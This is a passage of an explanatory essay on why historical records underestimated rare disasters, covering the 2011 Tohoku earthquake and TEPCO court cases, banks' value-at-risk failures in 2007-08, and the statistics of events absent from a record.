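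McCaffrey also estimated the size and frequency of the largest earthquakes. For Japan he assumed a rupture 654 km long and an average slip of 0.000025 of that length, or about 16 m. At his plate speed of 62 to 81 mm a year, the plates take about 230 years to move that far. He assumed that the largest earthquakes account for only 43% of the total movement, which makes the interval between them about 530 years. He calculated a maximum magnitude of 9.0, almost exactly that of the earthquake that struck three years after his paper was published. The paper was hardly a specific warning, since it found that nearly every subduction zone in the world could produce a magnitude 9 every few centuries. The National Research Council committee saw no sign that Japanese disaster planners had considered his paper or Stein and Okal's.

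Kagan and Jackson's case that the earthquake should not have been a surprise begins with the same comparison between zones. They estimated the *corner magnitude*, the size above which earthquakes are much rarer than expected from the pattern of smaller ones, for 18 subduction zones and found no statistically significant differences. If all the zones share one value, a giant earthquake in any of them is evidence about Tohoku. Using the frequency of moderate earthquakes and a worldwide corner magnitude published in 2004, they calculated that earthquakes of magnitude 9 or larger should occur 5.2 times a century. Five had occurred in the past hundred years, though Kagan and Jackson called the closeness of the match a coincidence.

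They also tried the regional record alone, using the earthquakes of 1977 to 2010 along the 3,000 km from Japan to Kamchatka. The best estimate of the corner magnitude was 8.7, but the data could not rule out any higher value, and the lowest value consistent with them was about 8.2. Their "simple statistical test" would already have cast doubt on the official limit of 7.7, but it could not have shown whether the true limit was 8.5 or 9.5.

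### Balancing the books of a fault

Plate motion provides a way to estimate the largest earthquake that depends much less on past ones. The Pacific plate slides under Japan at about 8 cm a year. Where the boundary is stuck, the rock on both sides bends and stores the missing movement until an earthquake releases it. Over a long enough time, earthquakes must release as much moment as the plates supply. The yearly supply is

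$$\dot{M} = \chi\,\mu\,L\,W\,v$$

This is the moment formula for a single earthquake, with the plate speed v in place of the slip, multiplied by χ, the locked share of the fault. The rest creeps without earthquakes and stores no strain.

If a fault 500 km long and 100 km wide, with a stiffness of 4 × 10¹⁰ newtons per square metre, is fully locked, it accumulates 1.6 × 10²⁰ newton-metres of seismic moment a year. Ozawa and colleagues, whom Kagan and Jackson cite, gave 1.63 × 10²⁰ for much of the same trench. At that rate, the roughly 4 × 10²² newton-metres released in 2011 would take about 250 years to accumulate. A magnitude 8 earthquake releases 1.26 × 10²¹, less than eight years' worth.

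If no earthquake here ever exceeded magnitude 8, it would have taken about 41 earthquakes of that size to account for the plate motion over the 325 years covered by the civil engineers' list of past events. Nobody who knew the history could have believed there were so many. But this number depends heavily on the assumptions. The table keeps the fault length at 500 km and the plate speed at 8 cm a year.

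| Fault width, stiffness and locked share | Supply a year (N·m) | Years to store the 2011 moment | Magnitude 8 earthquakes needed in 325 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km, 4 × 10¹⁰, all locked | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 250 | 41 |
| 100 km, 4 × 10¹⁰, half locked | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 500 | 21 |
| 30 km, 3 × 10¹⁰, all locked | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,100 | 9 |
| 100 km, 4 × 10¹⁰, one-tenth locked | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2,500 | 4 |

A cap near magnitude 8 would be defensible in the last row, where the few large earthquakes in the record would be about enough to use up the supply, but not in the first two. The argument for a magnitude 9 therefore depended on how much of the fault was locked, and over what width.

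By 2000, satellite positioning showed that the coast was being squeezed from east to west and that strain was building up off Sendai. But the instruments were on land, about 200 km from the trench, and the greatest slip in 2011, as much as 60 m by one estimate, was at the trench.

The earthquake record was a misleading guide to the locked share. A seismologist can estimate that share by dividing the moment released by known earthquakes by the moment the plates supply, but the result will be low wherever the record lacks a giant earthquake, and the seismologist may conclude that the fault creeps. Kagan and Jackson found that across the world's subduction zones this ratio was below one in a shorter catalogue and close to one in a longer one, mainly because the longer one included a few very large earthquakes off South America and Sumatra. So the short historical window could distort even a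 method designed not to depend on it. Kagan and Jackson put the locked share at 50 to 100%, which rules out the last row.

### What was still uncertain

Kagan and Jackson wrote after the earthquake, and their earlier work was less decisive than their title suggests. By their own account, the same method had given 8.5 to 8.7 for subduction zones in papers from 1997 and 2002, and about 9.6 in 2004. The difference came mainly from the assumed width, stiffness and locked share. Doubling any of these raises the corner magnitude by about 0.6. They call the remaining range of 8.5 to 9.7 "annoyingly imprecise". But even its lower end was far above the magnitudes on the official map, so an engineer in 2008 did not need a more precise estimate.

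Their estimate of how often such earthquakes happen is weaker. They gave 300 to 400 years for magnitude 9 or larger off Tohoku, and tested this against the 1,142 years between Jogan and 2011. If such earthquakes arrive at random with an average interval T, the chance of a gap that long is

$$P = e^{-1142/T}$$

which is 5% when T is 382 years and only about 2% when T is 300. Most of their range therefore fails the usual 5% test. They concluded that history does not conflict with the estimate because the record may have missed some events, and some researchers think that the earthquake of 1611 was about as large as that of 2011. That may be right, but other estimates go up to 1,000 years, and the sand layers fit the longer intervals better.

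The disaster also started an argument about hazard maps in general. In 2012 Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu argued that such maps often fail, and that their makers should publish the uncertainties and test the maps against later earthquakes. Arthur Frankel, of the US Geological Survey, published a reply in 2013 defending the maps. The Japanese mapmakers had left out a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, and a single earthquake is enough to show that an excluded event is possible. If they had given it a low probability instead, one earthquake could not have refuted their map. Their error was in what they fed into the calculation, so it does not discredit probabilistic mapping itself. Stein and Geller had themselves put much of the blame on the characteristic earthquake model.

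Specialists have since moved away from using local history to set the maximum magnitude. Berryman, Wallace and colleagues (2015) compiled a worldwide description of subduction faults for hazard modellers, and recognised from the start that the historical period is too short to establish either how often earthquakes occur or how large they can be. *GEAR1 forecast*, a later revision of Kagan and Jackson's figures, gives corner magnitudes of 8.9 to 9.6 for major subduction zones. The forecasters note that purely statistical estimates tend to grow over time, as larger earthquakes occur.

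### How the courts judged it

Japanese judges disagreed on the narrower question of whether a tsunami higher than the plant's 10 m ground was foreseeable from the information available before 2011.

In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of professional negligence, finding that they could not have foreseen the huge tsunami, as Fortune (2022) reported. They were the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and two former vice-presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, who had made the July 2008 decision to ask for more research. In July 2022 the same court took the opposite view in a civil suit that shareholders had brought on TEPCO's behalf, and ordered the three men and the former president Masataka Shimizu to pay the company 13 trillion yen. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges found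 that protective measures could have been finished in about two years, and pointed out that TEPCO had already made some rooms at the plant watertight.

The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* described this as at odds with the civil judgment. The two rulings could both be legally valid, since a criminal conviction needs stronger proof than a civil award. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto final. Katsumata had died the previous October, which ended the case against him. In the legal commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, Masahide Maeda (2025) considered the Supreme Court's decision the expected result under Japanese case law on negligence.

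Three months later, on 6 June 2025, the Tokyo High Court cancelled the award in the civil case and dismissed all the shareholders' claims, which had grown to 23.4 trillion yen. According to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025), the case centred on the managers' response to the Headquarters' 2002 assessment, and the judges found that a tsunami of up to 15 m was not foreseeable. MarketBeat reported that Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, called the ruling "logically flawed". He argued that it would mean nobody could be liable for any safety failure, because nobody can yet predict earthquakes and tsunamis. He is right that a duty to foresee the exact wave would be meaningless. But the judges also had to consider how far a manager should have trusted an assessment that another government council had declined to adopt, and reasonable people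 disagreed about that. The plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

Evacuees cited the Jogan evidence when they sued the state. On 26 January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that the state could not have foreseen that an earthquake on the scale of Jogan would send a tsunami over the site, according to a summary from Japan's Ministry of Justice, *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*. This agrees with TEPCO's trial calculation from the Jogan model, at least for the height at the shore. The judges did not need to decide whether the 2002 assessment made such a tsunami foreseeable, because they held that even if it did, there was no proof that an order from the ministry would have prevented the accident.

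Other courts had reasoned in the same way since June 2022, when the Supreme Court cleared the state. In one case, the judge said that a seawall built to the tsunami estimate of the time would not have kept the water out, according to TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*. *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine evacuee suits on 22 January 2026. A list from the science ministry, MEXT's *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧* (2026), includes the January 2024 ruling among those that became final that day.

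Courts have continued to order TEPCO to pay damages. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court awarded about 90 million yen to 103 plaintiffs and again cleared the state, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). On 28 October the Tokyo District Court awarded 63 million yen to 212 residents, according to Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상* (2026). These awards do not settle whether the tsunami was foreseeable, because Japanese law makes a nuclear plant's operator pay for accident damage even if it was not at fault.

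## How did value at risk leave out the losses of 2007 and 2008?

To calculate value at risk, most banks worked out what their current portfolio would have lost on each day of the past few years. In 2007 those years had been calm, so the calculated losses were small. At UBS the calculation left out the largest risk altogether. The bank held about $50 billion of a new kind of mortgage security that had never been through a fall in house prices, and its risk managers estimated the risk from the history of safer bonds.

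### Replaying the last 250 days

The usual method is *historical simulation*. Suppose a trader holds $100 million of shares and $100 million of government bonds. For each of the last 250 trading days, about a year, a computer looks up how far shares and bonds moved and applies those moves to today's holdings. It doesn't matter what the trader held at the time. This gives 250 imaginary results, and the computer sorts them from worst to best. The five worst might look like this:

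| Rank | Shares | Bonds | Loss on today's portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.1% | +0.4% | $2.7 million |
| 2 | −2.4% | 0.0% | $2.4 million |
| 3 | −2.2% | +0.1% | $2.1 million |
| 4 | −1.2% | −0.7% | $1.9 million |
| 5 | −2.0% | +0.3% | $1.7 million |

One per cent of 250 is 2.5, so the bank can take the third-worst loss, $2.1 million, as its one-day 99% VaR.

The method doesn't require anyone to assume a bell curve or any other shape for the losses, but every answer has to come from the list. If the bank asks for a 99.9% or a 99.99% figure instead, it gets $2.7 million either way, because that is the largest loss on the list. If shares fall 8% tomorrow, the trader loses about $8 million, which the method would not have given at any confidence level.

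The ceiling can be lower than the worst move in each market would suggest. On the worst days in the table, bonds mostly held steady or rose, which reduced the loss. If the share fall of the worst day coincided with the bond fall of the fourth-worst, the loss would be $3.8 million, above the ceiling even though both moves are in the window. Credit Suisse had a version of this problem in 2007. After seven exceptions in the third quarter, it announced that it would allow for higher correlations between assets, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*.

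If the trader then adds $1 billion of a bond whose price never moved by more than 0.01% on any day of the window, the portfolio becomes six times as large. But each loss on the list changes by at most $100,000, so VaR rises by less than 5%.

### A relatively bad day

The stock market crash of October 1987 led to VaR. By 1989 Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of JP Morgan, wanted a daily "4:15 Report" that put all of the bank's market risk in one place. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, recounts in his speech *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009) that Weatherstone wanted to know how much the bank could lose if the next day was a "relatively bad" one. Weatherstone was asking about a bad day, not the worst day. JP Morgan published its method in 1996, and two years later a separate company, RiskMetrics, began selling advice on it.

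Regulators then built the number into the rules on bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), a bank could use its own model if it calculated a 99% VaR every day, assumed a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, and used at least one year of past data. Its capital for market risk then had to be at least

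$$\text{capital} = \max\left(\text{VaR}_{t-1},\; 3 \times \frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\text{VaR}_{t-i}\right)$$

which is yesterday's VaR or three times the average of the last sixty business days, whichever is higher. A bank could get the ten-day figure by scaling up the one-day figure, usually by the square root of ten. For the trader above, that makes $6.6 million, and three times that is about $20 million, more than seven times the worst loss in the window.

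So the rule went well beyond the historical record, and the Committee had good reasons for the multiplier. It said that market prices make extreme moves more often than simple models assume, and that "the past is not always a good approximation of the future". Banks complained that the factor of three was too high. Supervisors also counted a bank's exceptions and raised the multiplier if there were too many, as they still do. *UBS logs three VAR breaches on legacy Credit Suisse positions*, a Risk.net report, describes the bank as two exceptions short of a higher multiplier.

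But a multiplier only enlarges the risk that the model already measures. The VaR part of the capital charge for the trader's extra $1 billion bond is less than $1 million, even after the scaling and the tripling.

### A borrowed record

UBS's $50 billion consisted of the top slices of *collateralised debt obligations*, or CDOs. To make one, a bank first pools thousands of mortgages and sells claims on the payments in slices, with the lowest slice taking the first losses. It then pools some of the riskier slices from many such deals and slices that pool again. The top slice of this second pool, called *super senior*, loses money only after losses have wiped out every slice beneath it.

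An invented example shows how misleading this protection can be. Suppose a CDO holds slices that each absorb losses between 5% and 8% of their mortgage pool, and that the CDO's lower slices absorb losses of up to 40% of its value before the super senior slice loses anything. If every mortgage pool loses 5%, nobody in the CDO loses anything. At 6.2% the lower slices are wiped out, and at 8% the super senior slice is too. If the pools go bad together, a rise of 1.8 percentage points in mortgage losses takes the super senior slice from untouched to worthless.

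Rating agencies gave the super senior slices AAA, their highest grade. UBS kept the slices from CDOs it had put together, partly because they paid too little interest to attract outside investors, and it bought others. Just before the crisis it held $50 billion of them, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's report on its investigation. UBS treated these positions as "VaR neutral", so they did not appear in its key internal risk reports.

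To reprice a security on each past day, a risk manager needs to know what it, or something like it, was worth that day. The super senior slices had hardly any price history, and none that included a housing slump. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, explains that UBS filled the gap by mapping its AAA slices to the yields of ordinary AAA corporate bonds, which he calls "an act of blind faith in the credit rating". The calculation therefore treated the slices as if they were the debts of very solid companies. The bonds' good record was a poor guide to the slices' risk, because companies rarely all default in the same year, whereas a nationwide fall in house prices hits every mortgage pool at once.

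The AAA rating was also based on the historical record. According to Jorion, the agencies chose a target default rate from the past record of each rating, then worked out how thick the lower slices had to be to meet it. That thickness depended heavily on how likely the underlying loans were to default together, which the agencies had estimated from a period of rising house prices. UBS therefore used the price history of corporate bonds and relied on a rating that assumed the housing market would go on as before. Tsunami planners had a similar gap in their data for the trench off Fukushima. They had no recorded earthquake to model there, so they left the trench out. UBS filled its gap with a number, which may be worse, because nobody could see that anything was missing.

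Hedging hid the rest of the risk, because UBS's reports to senior managers showed positions only after subtracting the hedges. UBS had insured some positions with specialist bond insurers, but the insurers weakened along with the CDOs, since an insurer that had to pay out on many CDOs at once might not be able to pay. Other hedges covered losses only up to 2 to 4% of the securities' value, but UBS still left these positions out of the totals, even though it could recover at most $40 million on $1 billion of securities.

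### What UBS lost, and what it had heard

Between 2007 and the middle of 2008, UBS wrote down $42.8 billion. The super senior CDOs accounted for $21.7 billion of this, over 40% of the bank's holdings of them just before the crisis. The rest came from AAA mortgage and consumer-loan securities that its treasury desk had bought, and from Dillon Read Capital Management, a fund business that UBS had started in-house. The treasury desk had assumed it could sell its securities within a month at an acceptable price. It could not, and UBS wrote off $1.99 billion of its liquidity reserve.

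The trouble first appeared in the daily figures in the third quarter of 2007, with 16 exceptions. Another 13 followed in the fourth quarter, which by Jorion's count made 29 in a year when two or three would have been normal. If the model had been right and the days independent, the chance of 29 exceptions would have been less than one in a billion billion. The days weren't independent, but that is a weak defense of the model.

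UBS also used stress tests, and the group's executives relied mainly on these. Stress tests should make up for VaR's dependence on past data, because a tester can pick any scenario, however unlikely. But UBS took its scenarios from historical statistics too. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the bank had considered harsher parameters, which might have anticipated the crisis, and had "discarded" them "as unrealistic". A TEPCO manager used much the same word about defences against a 15.7 m flood. In both cases people considered a larger figure and rejected it because it did not fit their experience.

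UBS also compared its losses with recent history when it explained them. Its chief executive, Marcel Rohner, blamed heavy holdings in a market that "has for many years had low volatility", according to Risk.net's *UBS expects subprime losses of $680 million in third quarter*. The bank described the fall in August as "more sudden and more severe than in recent history" in a statement quoted in Accountancy Age's *UBS bank battered by sub-prime write downs* (2007).

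An earlier loss helped lead UBS to its losses on CDOs. The bank had lost heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s and concluded that assets it could not sell were dangerous. It then strictly preferred securitised assets, which it could sell easily, at least in normal markets. The lesson was reasonable given the bank's own record, but it made CDOs look safe.

Staff inside the bank gave warnings, but not quite the ones it needed. From early 2007, analysts in its fixed-income research group questioned whether models could value subprime mortgage securities properly, and gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". But they did not expect AAA securities to suffer, so they never warned about the $50 billion. The internal auditors came closer when they pointed out, at a group risk committee meeting about the losses at Dillon Read, that a AAA rating on a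 CDO did not mean what it meant on other debt. The committee ordered a review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. Meanwhile, the fixed-income managers added more super senior CDOs in the second quarter of 2007 and considered asking for higher risk limits.

The Commission noted that some competitors had begun cutting their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that nobody could have foreseen the practical consequences of the crisis or its speed. Its observation that most of UBS's business lines had no limit on the face value of these positions is more convincing. The bank could have set a limit of, say, $10 billion without any price history or view on house prices, just as TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors without agreeing on the height of the wave.

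### Ten years against three hundred

The British economy was exceptionally steady in the period that banks took as normal. Haldane called the years from 1998 to 2007 the Golden Decade and compared them with British data going back to 1857 for the economy and to around 1700 for financial markets. Over the long run, the standard deviation of GDP growth was about four times as large as in the Golden Decade, that of inflation seven times, and that of earnings growth twelve times. British regulators told banks to prepare for a one-in-25-year shock. In the 25 years before 2007, the worst GDP figure was a fall of 1.4%, but in the long record a one-in-25-year fall averages 3.8%. In 2009 Britain's GDP fell by more than 4%.

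In Haldane's table, the standard deviation of monthly share-price changes was 4.1% both in the Golden Decade and over three centuries. A risk manager who used that figure to check whether the recent window was unusually calm would have found nothing wrong. The two records differed in their extremes, with a kurtosis of 3.8 for the decade and 62.3 for the three centuries. Some of the extreme months were gains, so the gap overstates the danger to someone who owns shares, but it still shows how little ten years of data can reveal about rare months. Measured against the Golden Decade, the fall in share prices in September 1720, when the South Sea bubble burst, was a 12.7-standard-deviation event.

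Haldane also tried to estimate the size of the error. He took the returns on British banks' shares up to July 2007 and calculated the loss that only one return in ten would exceed. These VaRs measure the risk of owning a bank's shares, not the risk on its trading desks. When he added the crisis, they rose by almost 60% on average, and for some banks they more than doubled. He then priced put options, which insure against falls in share prices. A seller in mid-2007 who used the Golden Decade as a guide would have charged about 45% too little for an option that paid out on any fall from the current price, and nearly 90% too little for one that paid out only after a fall of half, the kind of event missing from that period.

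The markets of 1720 and the GDP figures of 1857 may have little bearing on a modern bank, and some of the worst years in the record came from world wars. Haldane called his examples "no more than illustrative", and that seems right. A planner can still take the older record seriously without expecting 1720 to return, because ten good years are poor evidence that bad ones have stopped.

A well-known remark from the crisis involves the same confusion. In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the Financial Times that the firm was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Haldane noted that if returns follow the bell curve, a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations should happen about once in the age of the universe, and a loss of 25 standard deviations should take 6 × 10¹²⁴ times as long. His simpler explanation was that the model was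 wrong.

A bank expresses a loss in standard deviations by dividing it by a standard deviation estimated from the historical window. If a price's daily standard deviation was 0.7% in that window, a fall of 6% is 8.6 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the bell curve. If the true standard deviation has since risen to 2%, the same fall is three standard deviations, which should happen about once in three years. An out-of-date estimate probably accounts for much of Viniar's figure of 25 standard deviations.

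### Disaster myopia and the banker's reply

*Disaster myopia* is the tendency to underestimate the chance of rare disasters. People judge an event to be less likely the longer ago it last happened, and once the chance seems low enough they treat it as zero. Drivers slow down after passing an accident and speed up again later. Haldane argued that many risk models had the same fault built in, because their builders fed them huge quantities of recent data, and the volume of data made the results look precise. He thought the authorities were just as prone to it, and that the stress tests they required relied too heavily on the Golden Decade. He suggested that risk managers might forget after about ten years, since crises had come in 1987, 1998 and 2007, but three crises are little evidence for this.

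Haldane had also heard a less innocent explanation than disaster myopia. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, invited banks to discuss stress testing. The officials asked why the banks' scenarios were so mild. When one banker replied that nobody had any reason to run a severe test and show it to management, the others looked at their shoes. The banker's reasoning was that if a shock that bad came, the people concerned would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank.

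This is one anecdote about an unnamed person, told after events had proved him right. The Swiss investigation, by contrast, found no evidence that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The purchases of spring 2007 also suggest that the buyers believed their own reports.

Both accounts can be true. The banker meant that a bank's staff gained nothing from looking for very large losses, not that they committed fraud, and people who don't look can sincerely say they saw nothing. The Commission noticed something similar at UBS, where the business side found risk controls tedious and obstructive, and staff tended to do them as quickly and minimally as possible.

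### Too high for years, then too low for months

UBS was an extreme case, but ordinary cases erred in the same direction. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared the daily 99% VaRs of five large American banks with their actual trading results. Both worked at the Federal Reserve, which receives both sets of figures, and they kept the banks anonymous. Three of the five used plain historical simulation. The windows ran from one to five years and averaged about three, and the price data were on average about a month out of date.

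Before June 2007 the five banks' VaRs were roughly twice as high as they should have been, and losses almost never exceeded them. Part of the reason is that a bank's reported trading result includes fees and interest, which are nearly always positive and which VaR ignores. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7 to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two, instead of the expected 1%.

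Over the whole period, though, four of the five banks had about the right number of exceptions, because years of overly cautious estimates offset months when the estimates were not cautious enough. A supervisor who counted only the total would have passed them, even though almost every exception fell in the crisis, often close together. A bank can absorb a bad day every few months much more easily than the same number of bad days in a row. O'Brien had seen the same clustering in an earlier study of six banks around Russia's default in August 1998.

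The VaRs rose after June 2007, but over months, while the losses came within days. At the two worst banks, the VaRs barely rose.

### Short windows and long ones

Changing the length of the window exchanges one error for another, as the Basle Committee had described in 1996. A short window covers only recent shocks and can give a very low figure if it falls in a long quiet spell, while a long window responds slowly when markets change. The Committee had considered making banks use two windows, but decided this was not worth the cost and kept the one-year minimum.

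A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose prices move by 0.7% on a typical day for many years, which is about the level that Jorion gives for American shares from 2004 to 2006. Then comes a turbulent year in which they move by 2%, followed by calm again. A bank can use historical simulation over one year or five, or it can give recent days much more weight, with a rule such as

$$\sigma_t^2 = 0.94\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.06\,r_{t-1}^2$$

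Here σ is the estimated size of a typical daily move and r is yesterday's actual move. Under this rule the weight of any given day halves about every eleven trading days. If daily moves follow the bell curve within each period, the 99% VaR, as a percentage of the portfolio, comes out roughly as follows:

| Method | After 20 turbulent days | One year after calm returns |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy weight on recent days | 4.0 | 1.6 |
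| One-year window | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Five-year window | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Correct figure for that day | 4.7 | 1.6 |

If the bank gives recent days heavy weights, its estimate catches up within a month but later keeps no trace of the turbulence. If it uses five years of data, the estimate barely reacts when the trouble starts, but the bank still holds extra capital a year after it ends, until the turbulent days drop out of the window. No row does well in both columns, unless the bank only wants the correct figure for a calm day. A bank also wants to survive the next turbulent year, and the five-year figure is better for that, although it looks too high by the standard test. Regulators later added a separate VaR calculated on a period of stress, which partly avoids this choice.

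O'Brien and Szerszen tested faster-reacting GARCH models, which extend the weighting rule above, on the five banks' own trading results. The models produced the right number of exceptions before the crisis and fewer than the banks' VaRs during it, and the exceptions did not cluster. But the models overreacted to large one-day losses. They also used each bank's total result, so a manager could not use them to identify which position was dangerous. Shortening a plain historical window from two years to one helped only a little and did not reduce the clustering.

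None of these windows would have helped with the super senior CDOs. A fast method responds only after prices move, and the prices of these securities hardly moved until they collapsed. A window of three centuries would have been no better, because nobody had traded anything like these securities before.

### Was VaR wrong, or misused?

Jorion, who wrote the standard textbook on VaR, defended it. He called it a misconception to treat VaR as the worst possible loss, since some losses *should* exceed it. On this view the number did what it promised, and the fault lay with managers who asked it for something else, or with errors such as mapping a CDO to a corporate bond. Banks did differ widely, which supports him. The table gives the exceptions that he collected:

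| Bank (confidence level) | Expected in a year | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs (95%) | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Bear Stearns (95%) | 13 | 0 | 27 |
| JP Morgan Chase (99%) | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Credit Suisse (99%) | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| UBS (99%) | 3 | 0 | 29 |

Jorion's best example is Goldman Sachs, whose mortgage desk lost more than its VaR for several days in a row in December 2006. Managers took this as a sign that something had changed, investigated, and decided to cut the firm's exposure. They used VaR successfully as a warning, months before the crisis. But this works only for positions whose prices move, so it would have been little use to UBS's CDO desk in the same month. Merrill Lynch, another bank with large CDO holdings, admitted after the third quarter of 2007 that VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses".

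The defence is also weaker for regulators than for traders. The 1996 rule used a measure of losses on an ordinary bad day as the starting point for setting a bank's capital, which is meant to absorb extraordinary losses. UBS needed little capital for its positions, which the Swiss Commission noted was in line with international practice. If banks misused value at risk by following the rules, the rules are partly to blame.

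Jorion is more persuasive when he argues that better information was available. He cites a 2008 study by the economist Gunter Löffler, who found that standard statistical models of American house prices would have given a range of forecasts that included the actual fall. House prices had a longer and more varied record than CDOs did. A risk manager could have used that record to ask what would happen to a CDO if house prices fell, without needing a price history for the CDO itself. Seismologists could likewise ask about plate speeds off Tohoku, where there was better evidence about the physical cause than about the disaster.

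He dismissed the larger claims that banks and insurers based on VaR. At the end of 2007, Deutsche Bank reported that it needed €13,611 million of capital to cover its losses over a year with 99.98% confidence, a level that losses should exceed only once in 5,000 years. Jorion thought the true figure was uncertain by at least several billion euros. The insurer AIG used a similar calculation to justify its move into financial products, and maintained up to 2007 that it had $15 billion more capital than it needed. The US government's rescue of AIG eventually came to $170 billion.

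## How much can a record say about an event it does not contain?

An event's absence from a record is weak evidence against it if its return period is longer than the record. Analysts can learn more from the smaller events that the record contains, but their estimate then depends on the shape of the tail, which is hard to estimate from a short sample. Both approaches also assume that the future will resemble the past.

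### Missing by chance

Suppose a flood has a return period of T years, so that its chance in any year is 1/T, and suppose that the years are independent. The chance that a record of n years misses it altogether is

$$P(\text{missing}) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/T}$$

A 1,000-year event is absent from a 400-year record 67% of the time. British regulators told banks to prepare for a one-in-25-year shock, which is absent from a five-year window like the one at UBS 82% of the time. If magnitude 9 earthquakes strike off Tohoku every 530 years on average, as McCaffrey calculated, the civil engineers' 325-year list had a 54% chance of containing none.

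A record as long as an event's return period has a 37% chance of not containing that event. To have a 95% chance of containing a 1,000-year event, a record must cover about 3,000 years.

Real events may not be independent, but a short record can still easily miss them. If an earthquake came exactly every 1,000 years, a 400-year record would miss it 60% of the time. If financial shocks tended to come in pairs but still averaged one every 25 years, the five-year window would contain none 90% of the time, compared with 82% for independent shocks.

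### What zero events can rule out

In practice nobody knows T. An analyst has an empty record and wants to know how frequent the event could be. The usual method is to find the yearly probability p at which a blank record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Doctors call this the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons to use it when a report gives a complication rate of zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors. After 100 patients and no cardiac arrests, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

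After 400 years without an event, the limit is 3/400 per year, or one event every 133 years. At that rate, a power plant that runs for forty years would face a 26% chance of such an event, so the record does not rule out a risk that high.

The limit is not an estimate of the risk. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. A best guess needs a further assumption. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand, 400 quiet years would make the chance of an event next year 1 in 402. But few people who know about tsunamis would initially consider a yearly chance of 90% as likely as one of 1%.

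The 5% level is also a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a general formula that lets a researcher choose another level. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so 400 years without an event are consistent with a rate as high as one event every 87 years.

Eypasch and colleagues restrict the 3/n approximation to samples larger than 30. For five years without an event, it would give an upper bound of 60% a year, and the exact formula gives 45%. Bounds that high are almost uninformative, and the record of the most advanced AI systems is not much longer than five years. To show from an empty record alone that a flood has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, a dam engineer would need 30,000 years without such a flood.

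### Extrapolating from smaller events

The rule of three ignores everything except whether the event happened. A record with no 10 m wave may have dozens of waves between 1 and 3 m, and *extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that uses them to estimate the larger ones. Its main theorem concerns the largest value in a big batch of independent observations, such as the highest water level in each year. Whatever distribution the observations come from, if the suitably rescaled maxima settle into any pattern at all, it belongs to a single family, the *generalised extreme value* (GEV) distribution. The chance that a year's maximum is no higher than x is

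$$F(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

The location μ sets roughly where a typical year's maximum lies, and the scale σ sets how much the maxima vary from year to year. The shape ξ controls the tail. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a ceiling at μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, there is no ceiling, but very high values become rare quickly. If ξ is positive, they become rare much more slowly.

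The T-year *return level* is the height that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1/T. Setting F equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for x gives

$$x_T = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left\{\left[-\ln\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)\right]^{-\xi} - 1\right\}$$

When ξ is zero, this becomes μ − σ ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)]. The table shows wave heights for an invented coast with a location μ of 1 m and a scale σ of 0.6 m.

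| Shape ξ | 2-year level (m) | 10-year | 50-year | 1,000-year | 10,000-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 14.9 | 30.7 |

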